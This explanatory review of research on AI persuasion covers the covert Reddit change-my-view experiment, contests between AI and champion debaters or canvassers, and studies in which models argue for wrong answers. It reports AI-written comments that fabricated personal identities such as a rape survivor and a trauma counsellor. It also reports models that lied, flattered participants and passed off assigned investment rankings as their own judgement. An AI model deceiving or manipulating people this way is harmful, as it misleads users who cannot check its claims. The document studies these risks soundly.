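For the generic and personalised replies, the team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In every condition, the models drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. An account that looked like an ordinary member's posted the winning reply, usually about 15 minutes later.

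This was almost entirely a test of single messages. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts rarely posted more than once in the same discussion. The median comment was 226 words long, close to the length of the survey messages.

| Condition | Share of comments that earned an award | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among active users | Percentile among experts |
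|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

Active users had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. Experts, the forum's most successful arguers, had also earned at least 30 awards before that year began. The personalised replies did better than 98% of these experts.

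Personalisation contributed little or nothing, since the generic replies did almost as well and the two intervals overlap almost completely. In surveys, Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from tailored messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the benefit in conversation at 0.43 points. Training the model to imitate the forum's style seems to have made its replies less persuasive, perhaps because they became more like those of ordinary members.

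The percentiles don't show how experienced the people persuaded by the AI were. The original poster grants the award, and may be a veteran of hundreds of debates or a first-time poster. The abstract reports that the results held across topics and levels of readability, but it gives no success rate by the poster's experience. We can infer only that the forum's members are probably more practised in argument than the average survey participant.

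### Which comments the researchers counted

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 awards, a success rate of 7.7%, which is lower than the rate in any of the three conditions.

The reason is that the abstract's rates cover far fewer comments. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If each condition had a third of these, the average rate was 14.6%, which implies about 70 awards. (Even the highest rate, 18%, would give only 86.) So roughly half of the 137 awards went to comments outside the analysis. If the analysis included one comment per post, the other 1,305 or so comments earned about 67 awards, a rate of 5%.

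Some of those comments were on the deleted posts. Others must have been in discussions that the abstract leaves out, since it reports only 1,061 and the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied covers 1,515. The abstract describes the experiment as still under way, so the accounts may have kept posting after the team took its count. According to the forum's moderators, the team also changed its approach partway through, and it may have left out comments from before the change.

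Discarding deleted posts could have inflated the results. The political scientist Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, calls this a classic case of post-treatment bias, which comes from selecting data by something the experiment itself may have affected. Posters who found the replies useless might have been more likely to delete their posts, which would have removed failed attempts at persuasion from the analysis. Munger thinks this could explain the entire effect.

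As a rough check, if none of the 583 deleted posts led to an award, the success rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human baseline. The deletions could therefore account for about two thirds of the AI's apparent advantage, but not all of it. In the community-aligned condition, the rate would fall to about 4%, too close to the baseline to show a clear advantage with so few posts.

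### Whether the human comparison was fair

The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison between those three is sound. They did not assign any posts to human writers. The human baseline is the success rate of the replies people happened to write on the forum, and those replies differ from the AI's in other ways besides who wrote them.

Effort is an obvious difference between the AI and the forum's members. A member might write two quick sentences, whereas the AI wrote 16 drafts of a couple of hundred words and posted the best. Munger points out that few members would write as much, and considers the percentiles meaningless for this reason. That seems too harsh, because anyone using AI to persuade would have the same advantage. But because of this difference, the study can't show whether an AI would beat a skilled person who tried equally hard. Speed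 could also have helped the AI, though the researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for how soon a reply appeared.

The count favours the humans in one respect. A person's reply counted as a success if the poster granted an award at any point in the discussion beneath it, so someone whose opening comment failed could still succeed with a follow-up. The AI accounts rarely wrote a second comment.

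Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article by researchers in Melbourne, adds that the study did not control for bots and trolls. Some of the posters may have been programs. In a fairer test, researchers would pay some of the forum's experts to answer randomly chosen posts at the same length, and would count every post whether or not its author later deleted it.

### Invented witnesses

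One account described being raped at the age of 15, and others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments in the archive and checked samples by hand. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, in 42.9% of the comments, appealed to personal experience in 64.7%, and appealed to outside sources such as laws or research in 74.8%. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human replies contain no claim to authority.

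A program has no personal experience, so these claims were deceptive and count as manipulation. They are also hard for an experienced arguer to resist. Skill in argument helps a person notice a faulty inference or an odd statistic, but it doesn't help much with a stranger's account of his own past, which nobody on an anonymous forum can check. A member who believes the account is right to give it some weight. She can discount it only if she suspects that a program wrote it, and according to the abstract, no member ever raised that possibility.

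It is unknown how many of the awards depended on such stories, because Jaidka and Ahmed studied the comments' wording, not their success, and the archive does not record each comment's condition. Evidence from the British conversations suggests that lying does not always help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to rely on facts. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The test also involved false facts rather than false witnesses, who may be more moving.

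### What an award is worth

The posters had asked for arguments against their own opinions. Some people post on the forum because they already have doubts, and they may need little persuading. The posters are therefore poor stand-ins for people who have decided not to change their minds, such as the gatekeepers in the AI-box games.

An award can also mark a small change. A poster who still thinks teachers of scarce subjects should earn more might grant one for a consideration she had overlooked. In an example from the abstract, the poster thanks a member for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored". Because awards are public, some may also be a courtesy to a stranger who has made an effort.

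For these reasons, an award rate of 18% is not comparable with an 18-point shift in a survey. If 18 posters in 100 each moved by 10 points and the rest did not move, the average shift would be 1.8 points, well below the shift the survey messages produced. Nobody asked the posters to rate their views before or after, or checked later whether any change had lasted. The effect of the British conversations had more than halved within a month.

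The experiment makes it likely that a single AI-written message can win a concession from people who like to argue, and that it does so more often than a typical human reply. It is much weaker evidence that AI can overcome determined resistance. It also doesn't show how well the replies would have worked without the invented personal histories.

### The dispute and the unpublished paper

The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended, and argued that the importance of the subject justified breaking the rule. In April the moderators informed the members in a post called *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, and had switched from the "values based arguments" their ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without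 a new review. They noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone. Munger found that the researchers had falsely told one of their models that the participants had given informed consent.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported. The researchers' university formally warned the lead researcher, but judged the risks minimal and saw no grounds for suppressing the results. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, prepared legal demands against the team. The researchers then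 decided not to publish, so they may never fully explain which comments they counted and why.

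## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. They preregistered all four experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting any data. They also gave the people competing against AI more reason to make an effort than most members of the Reddit forum had, offering the best of the experts up to £1,000.

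The experts in these experiments were the persuaders. The audience was 6,923 members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They held 18,978 conversations. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well AI would persuade an experienced audience.

### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, each volunteer rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy before and after a text conversation. Each statement included its main drawback. One was that the UK should allow more immigrants even if this strains public services. Some volunteers talked with an AI or a person who argued for the statement, while the control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Nobody told the volunteers whether their partner was human. They had to complete at least two turns and could take up to ten,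 and the typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders and the AI were online during the same four-hour window each day, so that a program could randomly assign each volunteer a partner on arrival. This avoids the main problem with the human baseline on Reddit. The debaters and the AI argued for the same statements, to the same kinds of people, under the same rules.

The researchers used six models across the experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. For the policy conversations, they told each model to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier British experiments.

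### Who the human persuaders were

The first group was a representative sample of 132 people from Prolific, who had no preparation. The second came from a tournament that the researchers held beforehand. In it, 1,154 people competed in 9,475 conversations over three weeks and four rounds, and the most persuasive advanced each round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

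The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and had competed for nine years on average. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They voted for the policy statements they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else, including the AI, had to argue for the same ones. They had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. On top of their hourly pay, they earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, and averaged about £8.50.

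The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. They received the issues a week in advance and earned the highest pay, £140 an hour.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
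| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

AI moved the volunteers by about 13 points. Its lead over each group of human persuaders was far larger than chance would explain, and it was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The human groups differed less than their careers would suggest. The tournament winners beat the random laypeople by 2.5 points, but the debaters beat the tournament winners by only about one point, and the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. One explanation is that the professionals cannot use many of their skills in a text chat. A canvasser on a doorstep can use tone of voice and facial expression, and a debater normally speaks to a judge who has agreed to assess the arguments. Another possible explanation is that almost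 anyone who argues competently and tries hard gets most of the effect a person can achieve by typing for 14 minutes.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments, because a group average could hide a few exceptional individuals. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was still 4.0 points below the AI. Debaters held fewer than 20 conversations each on average in the first experiment, so someone could look exceptional by luck. To reduce this problem, the researchers pulled each estimate towards the average for that person's group. The adjustment could also hide someone who really was exceptional, but without it, only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16. Some people may be able to match the AI in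 this format, but the experiments found no evidence of one.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that an earlier debating program could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. More recently, *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model against human experts in Oxford-style debates and found that it argued well over several turns. Arguing well is a separate skill from persuading, since a debater can argue better than an opponent without changing any listener's mind.

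### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment was an attempt to close the gap from both sides. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They had received no feedback on their persuasiveness in the first experiment, but the tool let them reread their old conversations and see how far each had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in a conversation to see what the AI would have said in their place, read the AI's instructions, and chat with it themselves.

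The debaters partly learned to imitate the AI, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

The AI's handicap had a much bigger effect. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. Five replies from a debater therefore took almost eight minutes to arrive and totalled 270 words, fewer than one average reply from the AI.

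To remove this advantage, the researchers delayed one version of the AI by about 92 seconds per message and limited it to about 51 words. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore adjusted the instruction each day according to how the model had done so far:

new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

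Suppose a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, when it should have averaged 51. The new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words. If the model then kept to 41, its average for the whole experiment would be 51.

When the AI was restricted to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted about as many turns as before (6.4 against 6.5), so the unrestricted AI did not win by keeping people talking for longer. However, fact-checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12.

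People's ratings of their partner also suggest that slowing the AI mainly limited the information it could give, and that charm mattered less. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by almost 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7, and people found it more human-like.

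Across the human groups and AI versions, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 should help about as much as going from 10 to 20. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12, more than twice as many, but was no more persuasive than they were. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen by 4.2 points when its claims dropped from 37 to 12. On a logarithmic scale, going from 12 claims to 4.6 should lower the effect by about another 3.5 points. The debaters made up that difference in some other way, perhaps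 by choosing better facts or using them in better arguments.

The restriction also changed the delay, the length and the number of facts all at once. A long, instant reply might impress people or wear them down regardless of what it contains. A cleaner test would hold length and speed constant and vary only the number of factual claims. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to believe that the AI won because it could say more in the time available, but somewhat less certain that the facts were what mattered.

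### True and false claims

Persuading people with information seems legitimate. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who calls the result "good news for human reasonableness". He argues that if an AI needs evidence to persuade, what it can make people believe ultimately depends on what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

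Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract claims from the conversations and check them on the web. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally, and people could not tell them apart. Stafford's constraint therefore looks weak within a single conversation, because the AI needs only statements that sound like evidence, and a false statistic can sound as much like evidence as a true one.

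How much this matters depends on the model, because some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A volunteer who talked with one of the accurate models may have left better informed than after talking with a debater, while one who talked with an inaccurate model heard the same sort of argument with less accurate claims. The researchers point out that human campaigners are often selective or misleading too, so the fair comparison is with whatever persuasion the AI replaces.

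A model that gives a false figure may not be trying to deceive anyone, so it is unclear whether this counts as manipulation. But a listener who relies on the figure is no better protected than if the model had lied. Knowing the subject should help her notice the error, and experiments on assistants that argue for wrong answers test more directly whether it does.

### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured donations because people can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, and because the researchers had found in earlier work that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically. They chose Save the Children, a cause that the canvassers knew well. The canvassers' company, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After a conversation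 with a canvasser, Claude or the neutral control, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

This time the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, which had worked well in their research on political action. Compared with the control, the AI raised 17.2 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more, so the AI led by 10.8 pence (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who donated also gave more.

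By these figures, the AI was about 2.7 times as effective as the canvassers. Linch quotes "nearly 3x" from the paper, and its current abstract gives more than three times. These ratios deserve little weight because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from nothing to 12.8 pence. The difference in pence between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain.

Volunteers also rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as helping them plan when and how to donate, or starting with a small request and then making a larger one. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, though the researchers had told it to use only one. It may have used the others unprompted. But people who have just given money might also rate whoever asked for it more favourably, so the ratings could partly be a result of the donation rather than evidence of what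 led to it.

Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because gifts of less than a pound may reveal little about ordinary donations. The company's donors had given about £36.50 each on average. Giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes earlier is also easier than giving from one's own bank account. The experiment establishes that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but not that someone used to turning down charity appeals, or a manager with authority over a budget, would part with a sum they would miss.

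### How long the effect lasted

When the researchers contacted volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. In the team's earlier British experiments, more than a third of the effect remained after one month. Both results are for a single conversation with no later reinforcement, so they are compatible with a steady decline as people forget the facts, hear the other side, or return to their friends' views.

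Most of the change was therefore temporary. That matters a great deal for an election months away, but very little for a decision someone makes before the conversation ends. The volunteers who gave to Save the Children could not take the money back when the effect wore off, and an employee who approves a payment usually cannot either.

The researchers list other limits. All the conversations were in text, and people might do better by voice or face to face, where they can build rapport. The evidence for this is mixed, though. Recent studies have found that video is only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and that adding attentive listening to a video conversation didn't make it more persuasive. The researchers also don't know how AI would do when the stakes are high, as in choosing a candidate or making a large or regular donation. They add that 14 minutes of sustained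 attention is hard to get from anyone outside a paid survey. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports, for example, that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted in the 2026 American midterm elections replied to its chatbot.

Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional, which is lower than the experiments suggest. But Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, attracting attention and influencing whole populations, and Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI seems to have had in the world. An AI could be better than any canvasser once a conversation has started but worse at starting one. For someone who has already agreed to talk, the experiments are the more relevant evidence.

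### What the volunteers reveal about resistance

Tadepalli calls the experiments persuasion on "easy-mode" because participants have volunteered their attention, they trust the AI by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The first point is right. The last is less convincing, because people on Prolific sign up to earn money, about £12 an hour here, and the researchers chose which issue they would discuss. The issues included immigration, assisted suicide and the war in Ukraine, on which plenty of British people have firm opinions.

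Among volunteers who initially opposed the statement they discussed, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders. Overall, the AI's conversion rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than the humans' (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1).

The AI converted 48% of the people who initially disagreed with it in a quarter of an hour, but a conversion can be a small change of opinion, since it only requires crossing the middle of the scale. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 out of 100 counts as converted, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 does not, despite moving four times as far. Some people near the middle would also have crossed without any persuasion. That would raise the AI and human figures alike, so the gap between them is a more reliable guide than either figure alone. The gap shows that the AI keeps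 its advantage when the listener disagrees.

The AI's advantage over the humans seems to be larger among people who are more sceptical to begin with. The AI beat the humans by 8.7 points among volunteers at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, meaning that three quarters of the others agreed more than they did, and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th percentile. The researchers suggest that this is partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

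However, disagreement is a weak form of resistance. Unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, the volunteers had not decided in advance not to give in, and they had nothing to lose by changing an answer. They also didn't know they might be talking to a program built to produce facts faster than anyone could check them, so they had no particular reason to discount its fluency.

Knowledge of the issue is closer to the kind of experience a doctor or policy specialist has. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among volunteers who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is statistically reliable, but these figures compare AI with human persuaders. They don't show how far the knowledgeable volunteers moved, so they can't establish that informed people are harder for AI to persuade.

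A 5.4-point gap between the AI's effect and the humans' effect on knowledgeable people doesn't show how much knowledge protected them against the AI, whose average effect was about 13 points. The gap would be 5.4 if the AI moved them by 12 points and the humans by 6.6, which would mean knowledge gave almost no protection against the AI. It would also be 5.4 if the AI moved them by 6 points and the humans by 0.6, which would mean knowledge cut the AI's effect by more than half.

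Unless the human persuaders pushed knowledgeable volunteers in the wrong direction, the AI moved those volunteers by at least 5.4 points, so they were not completely immune. If knowledge weakens every persuader by the same proportion, the gap between the AI and the humans should shrink by that proportion too. It shrank from 7.0 to 5.4 points, or by 23%, so a rough estimate is that knowledgeable people moved about a quarter less than the others, which would be a real but modest defence. The assumption could easily be wrong, though, since informed people might see through a human's three or four claims and still be overwhelmed by the AI's 37.

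These volunteers were also knowledgeable only compared with the general public. If the two figures describe the 25th and 75th percentiles, as they do for initial agreement, a quarter of the sample knew at least as much as the "higher knowledge" group. Someone at that level might have followed the debate in Parliament on assisted suicide, but is unlikely to be a hospice doctor who has discussed it with dying patients for twenty years. We can't tell from the experiments whether the AI would shift that doctor's view by ten points or not at all.

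The debaters would have been better people to test on this question. They are practised in argument, they had researched the ten issues for hours, and 43 of them spent a further eight hours studying the AI's methods, but they did so as its opponents rather than its audience. A simple extension could have them rate statements they sincerely reject, talk with the AI for 14 minutes knowing that it is trying to persuade them, and then rate the statements again. A control group of debaters would have a neutral chat instead. The study should also ask them again a month later, because they may need time to think of counterarguments.

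## Assistants that argue for a wrong answer

Experiments in which a model argues for a known falsehood come closer to measuring manipulation than experiments in which it argues about public policy. Someone who changes her mind about immigration after talking with an AI may have good reasons, but if she gives up a correct answer to a physics question, she has made a mistake. If the AI invented facts to persuade her, it has also deceived her.

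### Talking people out of correct answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 934 people received advice. Everyone first answered up to 30 questions, mostly on physics, logic and probability, by choosing between two options and rating their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards. It moves forwards, because the heavier air shifts towards the back. People in the first two experiments scored 49% on average, about the same as guessing.

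Each person then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the advisor might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

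In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about. A model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of the people who had seen the correct answers, and 89% of those who had not. These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because the model was arguing for the right answer about half the time on this question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance.

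The third experiment was a harder test. The fifth question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer as correct. About 3% of students should have switched answers by chance.

| Type of advice | Earlier advice | Gave up a correct answer after seeing earlier answers | Gave up a correct answer without seeing them |
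|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Overall, 42% gave up their answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint, so the model's arguments persuaded many more people than its verdict alone. Students who did not see the correct answers were about as likely to believe a model that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times (the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance).

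The highest figure, 67%, comes from students who knew that the model had answered all four questions correctly and that they themselves had confidently got two wrong. The researchers had chosen the questions to produce this difference. Deferring to an adviser with a better record than your own is reasonable, even though here it led to a mistake.

The participants were also overconfident. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a persuasive argument against an answer is twice as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' rule, if someone's confident answers are right 55% of the time, such an argument lowers the chance that her answer is right to 38%, so she should switch. If an expert's confident answers are right 95% of the time, the chance falls only to 90%, so she should keep her answer. Real experts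 might therefore give up far fewer correct answers than these students did. They might also try harder, since the students earned nothing for being right and talked for only about a minute per question in the first experiment.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants who acted as persuaders. The audience came from Prolific, was again confident about the questions, and saw the correct answers after each conversation. On the fifth question, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 78% when it argued for the right one. The human persuaders succeeded 33% and 65% of the time, so GPT-5's advantage was larger for wrong answers (30 percentage points) than for right ones (13 points).

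### What the deception looked like

Jones and colleagues used another model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. The AI persuaders made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% where they argued for a right one. When the persuader's first message complimented the participant's reasoning, the odds of persuading that person were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign these compliments at random, so they may not have caused the difference. Flattery also isn't essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 flattered people much less than GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive.

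Some falsehoods were hard to defend. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed this question and five others.

People were also poor at recognising what the model was doing. In the first experiment, participants who had seen it repeatedly argue for wrong answers rated it as very likely to have made errors, and about as likely to have been instructed to mislead them. Someone who attributes a false claim to a mistake may watch for more mistakes without suspecting that the whole argument is designed to mislead her. The theory of persuasion knowledge predicts that she will resist only once she suspects this.

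### Whether expertise helped

After the conversations, participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, on a five-point scale from "none" to "advanced", which meant a college major or professional work. Across the three subjects, those who had studied more were no harder to persuade (p = .40). For the subject of probability, those who had studied more were easier to persuade (p = .036), but with three subjects to test, there is about a one in seven chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

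This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the rating was a poor measure of expertise. It asked about study rather than knowledge, and only 3% of the answers were "advanced". It also had little to do with whether people could answer the questions. In the researchers' model, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.07 as the rating increased. If that is the gain for each step on the scale, the four steps from "none" to "advanced" multiply the odds by

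e^(4 × 0.07) ≈ 1.32,

which would raise a score of 50% to about 57%. The self-described experts would have got only about seven more questions in a hundred right. We shouldn't expect so small an advantage in knowledge to make much difference to persuasion.

Real expertise could also have opposite effects that cancel out. A physicist who had misjudged the balloon question should be easier to persuade with a correct explanation, while one who had judged it correctly should be harder to persuade with a false one. The reported results for expertise do not separate these cases, so the two effects could average to zero.

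Among people who were initially right, the models' predicted success rate fell from 82% for those who were 50% confident to 60% for those who were 90% confident. Among people who were initially wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence therefore made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right, which stubbornness alone would not explain. Confident people who were right may have known enough to spot flaws in the false arguments. Alternatively, the models may have argued better for the truth, since they used mathematics and scientific principles more often when defending the right answer. The truth had no advantage with the one-line hints, so its advantage seems to depend on people hearing the arguments.

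Need for cognition, or willingness to think hard, did predict resistance. The models' success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in people's scores. By that estimate, someone two standard deviations above average would give in about 16 points less often than someone two standard deviations below. This difference is useful, but much smaller than the 46-point gap between a model with a good record and one with a bad record when students saw the correct answers.

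Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully, or need for cognition, may be more useful than expertise. Their result fits the elaboration likelihood model. But need for cognition was one of ten traits they tested. After correction for the number of traits, its link with changes in confidence was significant (p = .009), but its link with switching answers narrowly missed significance (p = .054). They measured the trait with three statements about whether people avoid hard thinking, so it was also self-reported. A proper comparison with expertise would need a test of what people know.

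### Experienced investors

*Annie, Are You Okay?* found that the model swayed people with more expertise less. All 240 participants had invested in the stock market before. They ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and then ranked them again. The companies were real, but the researchers hid their names. The researchers assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in advance, and the model argued for it and presented it as its own judgement.

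All three companies were reasonable investments, and the model could use only figures and arguments that participants could also see. It was therefore deceptive about where its recommendation came from, but it did not invent evidence.

| Outcome | More expertise (88 people) | Less expertise (152 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.96 | 1.40 |
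| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's view | 20.3 points | 31.7 points |
| Gain in confidence (0 to 100 scale) | 4.0 points | 8.8 points |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust in the AI (0 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.75 |

People with more expertise moved less on every measure of behaviour. After the researchers corrected for comparing the groups on 15 outcomes, the differences in confidence, felt influence and moral trust were still significant, but the differences in rankings and willingness to invest were not. The share who changed their ranking was 13.4 percentage points lower among people with more expertise, with an uncorrected 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 26, so the protection could be substantial or close to nothing.

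Surprisingly, participants who gave the AI higher moral trust scores, rating it more ethical and sincere, followed it less. Experienced investors may have recognised that its facts were accurate and seen no reason to doubt its honesty, but disagreed about which facts mattered. People who felt less pushed may also have had less to resent. Participants in the study who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved towards it most, even though they rated its advice as less correct. Asking staff how much they trust an assistant would therefore tell an employer little about which of them it could mislead.

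### Why the two studies might differ

Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own expertise, but the investors' ratings probably reflected more experience. A third of the investors called themselves advanced, nine called themselves experts, and 92% owned stocks at the time, so most were rating themselves on something they did with their own money. The students were mostly rating how much they remembered studying a subject, and few had studied it at a high level.

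The investors' experience was also more relevant to the task. Someone who can read a price-to-earnings ratio can apply that skill to any three companies, but a general physics course helps less with a puzzle that researchers chose because people tend to get it wrong. People who have studied probability may even have learned that the right answer to such puzzles is often strange, which could make them more receptive to a confident argument for a strange answer.

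The investment task also left more room for doubt. An investor can accept everything the AI says in favour of one company and still prefer another because she worries more about risk. In the physics task, one of the two answers must be wrong, and an apparent proof that a participant can't fault seems to show which one. If this explanation is right, experienced people should resist persuasion better on matters of judgement than on technical questions outside their exact knowledge. But the investors' resistance doesn't show that they can detect falsehoods, because they were told none about the companies. Some may also have kept their ranking because they were more attached to their first choice.

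The results may not conflict. The investment study had only 88 people in its more experienced group, and the true effect could be small in both settings. Neither study tested what people knew, so neither can show how well experts resist false claims in their own field. Studies of doctors given wrong advice are better suited to this, because researchers can identify experts by their medical training instead of relying on self-ratings.

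### When wrong answers cost money

People might be more careful when mistakes cost them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer.

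People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When Claude argued for the right answers, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong ones, accuracy fell to 55.1%. The human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 17.5 points when it was not.

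Deception seems to have the larger effect here, but it also had more room to work. Without any persuasion, about 70 answers in 100 would have been right and 30 wrong. If nobody moved in the opposite direction to the persuasion, Claude spoiled

15.1 ÷ 70.2 ≈ 22%

of the answers that would have been right, and corrected

12.2 ÷ 29.8 ≈ 41%

of those that would have been wrong. For DeepSeek, the figures are 23% and 34%. By this measure, both models were better at correcting people than at misleading them. That may be because many of the wrong answers were guesses, which people give up easily.

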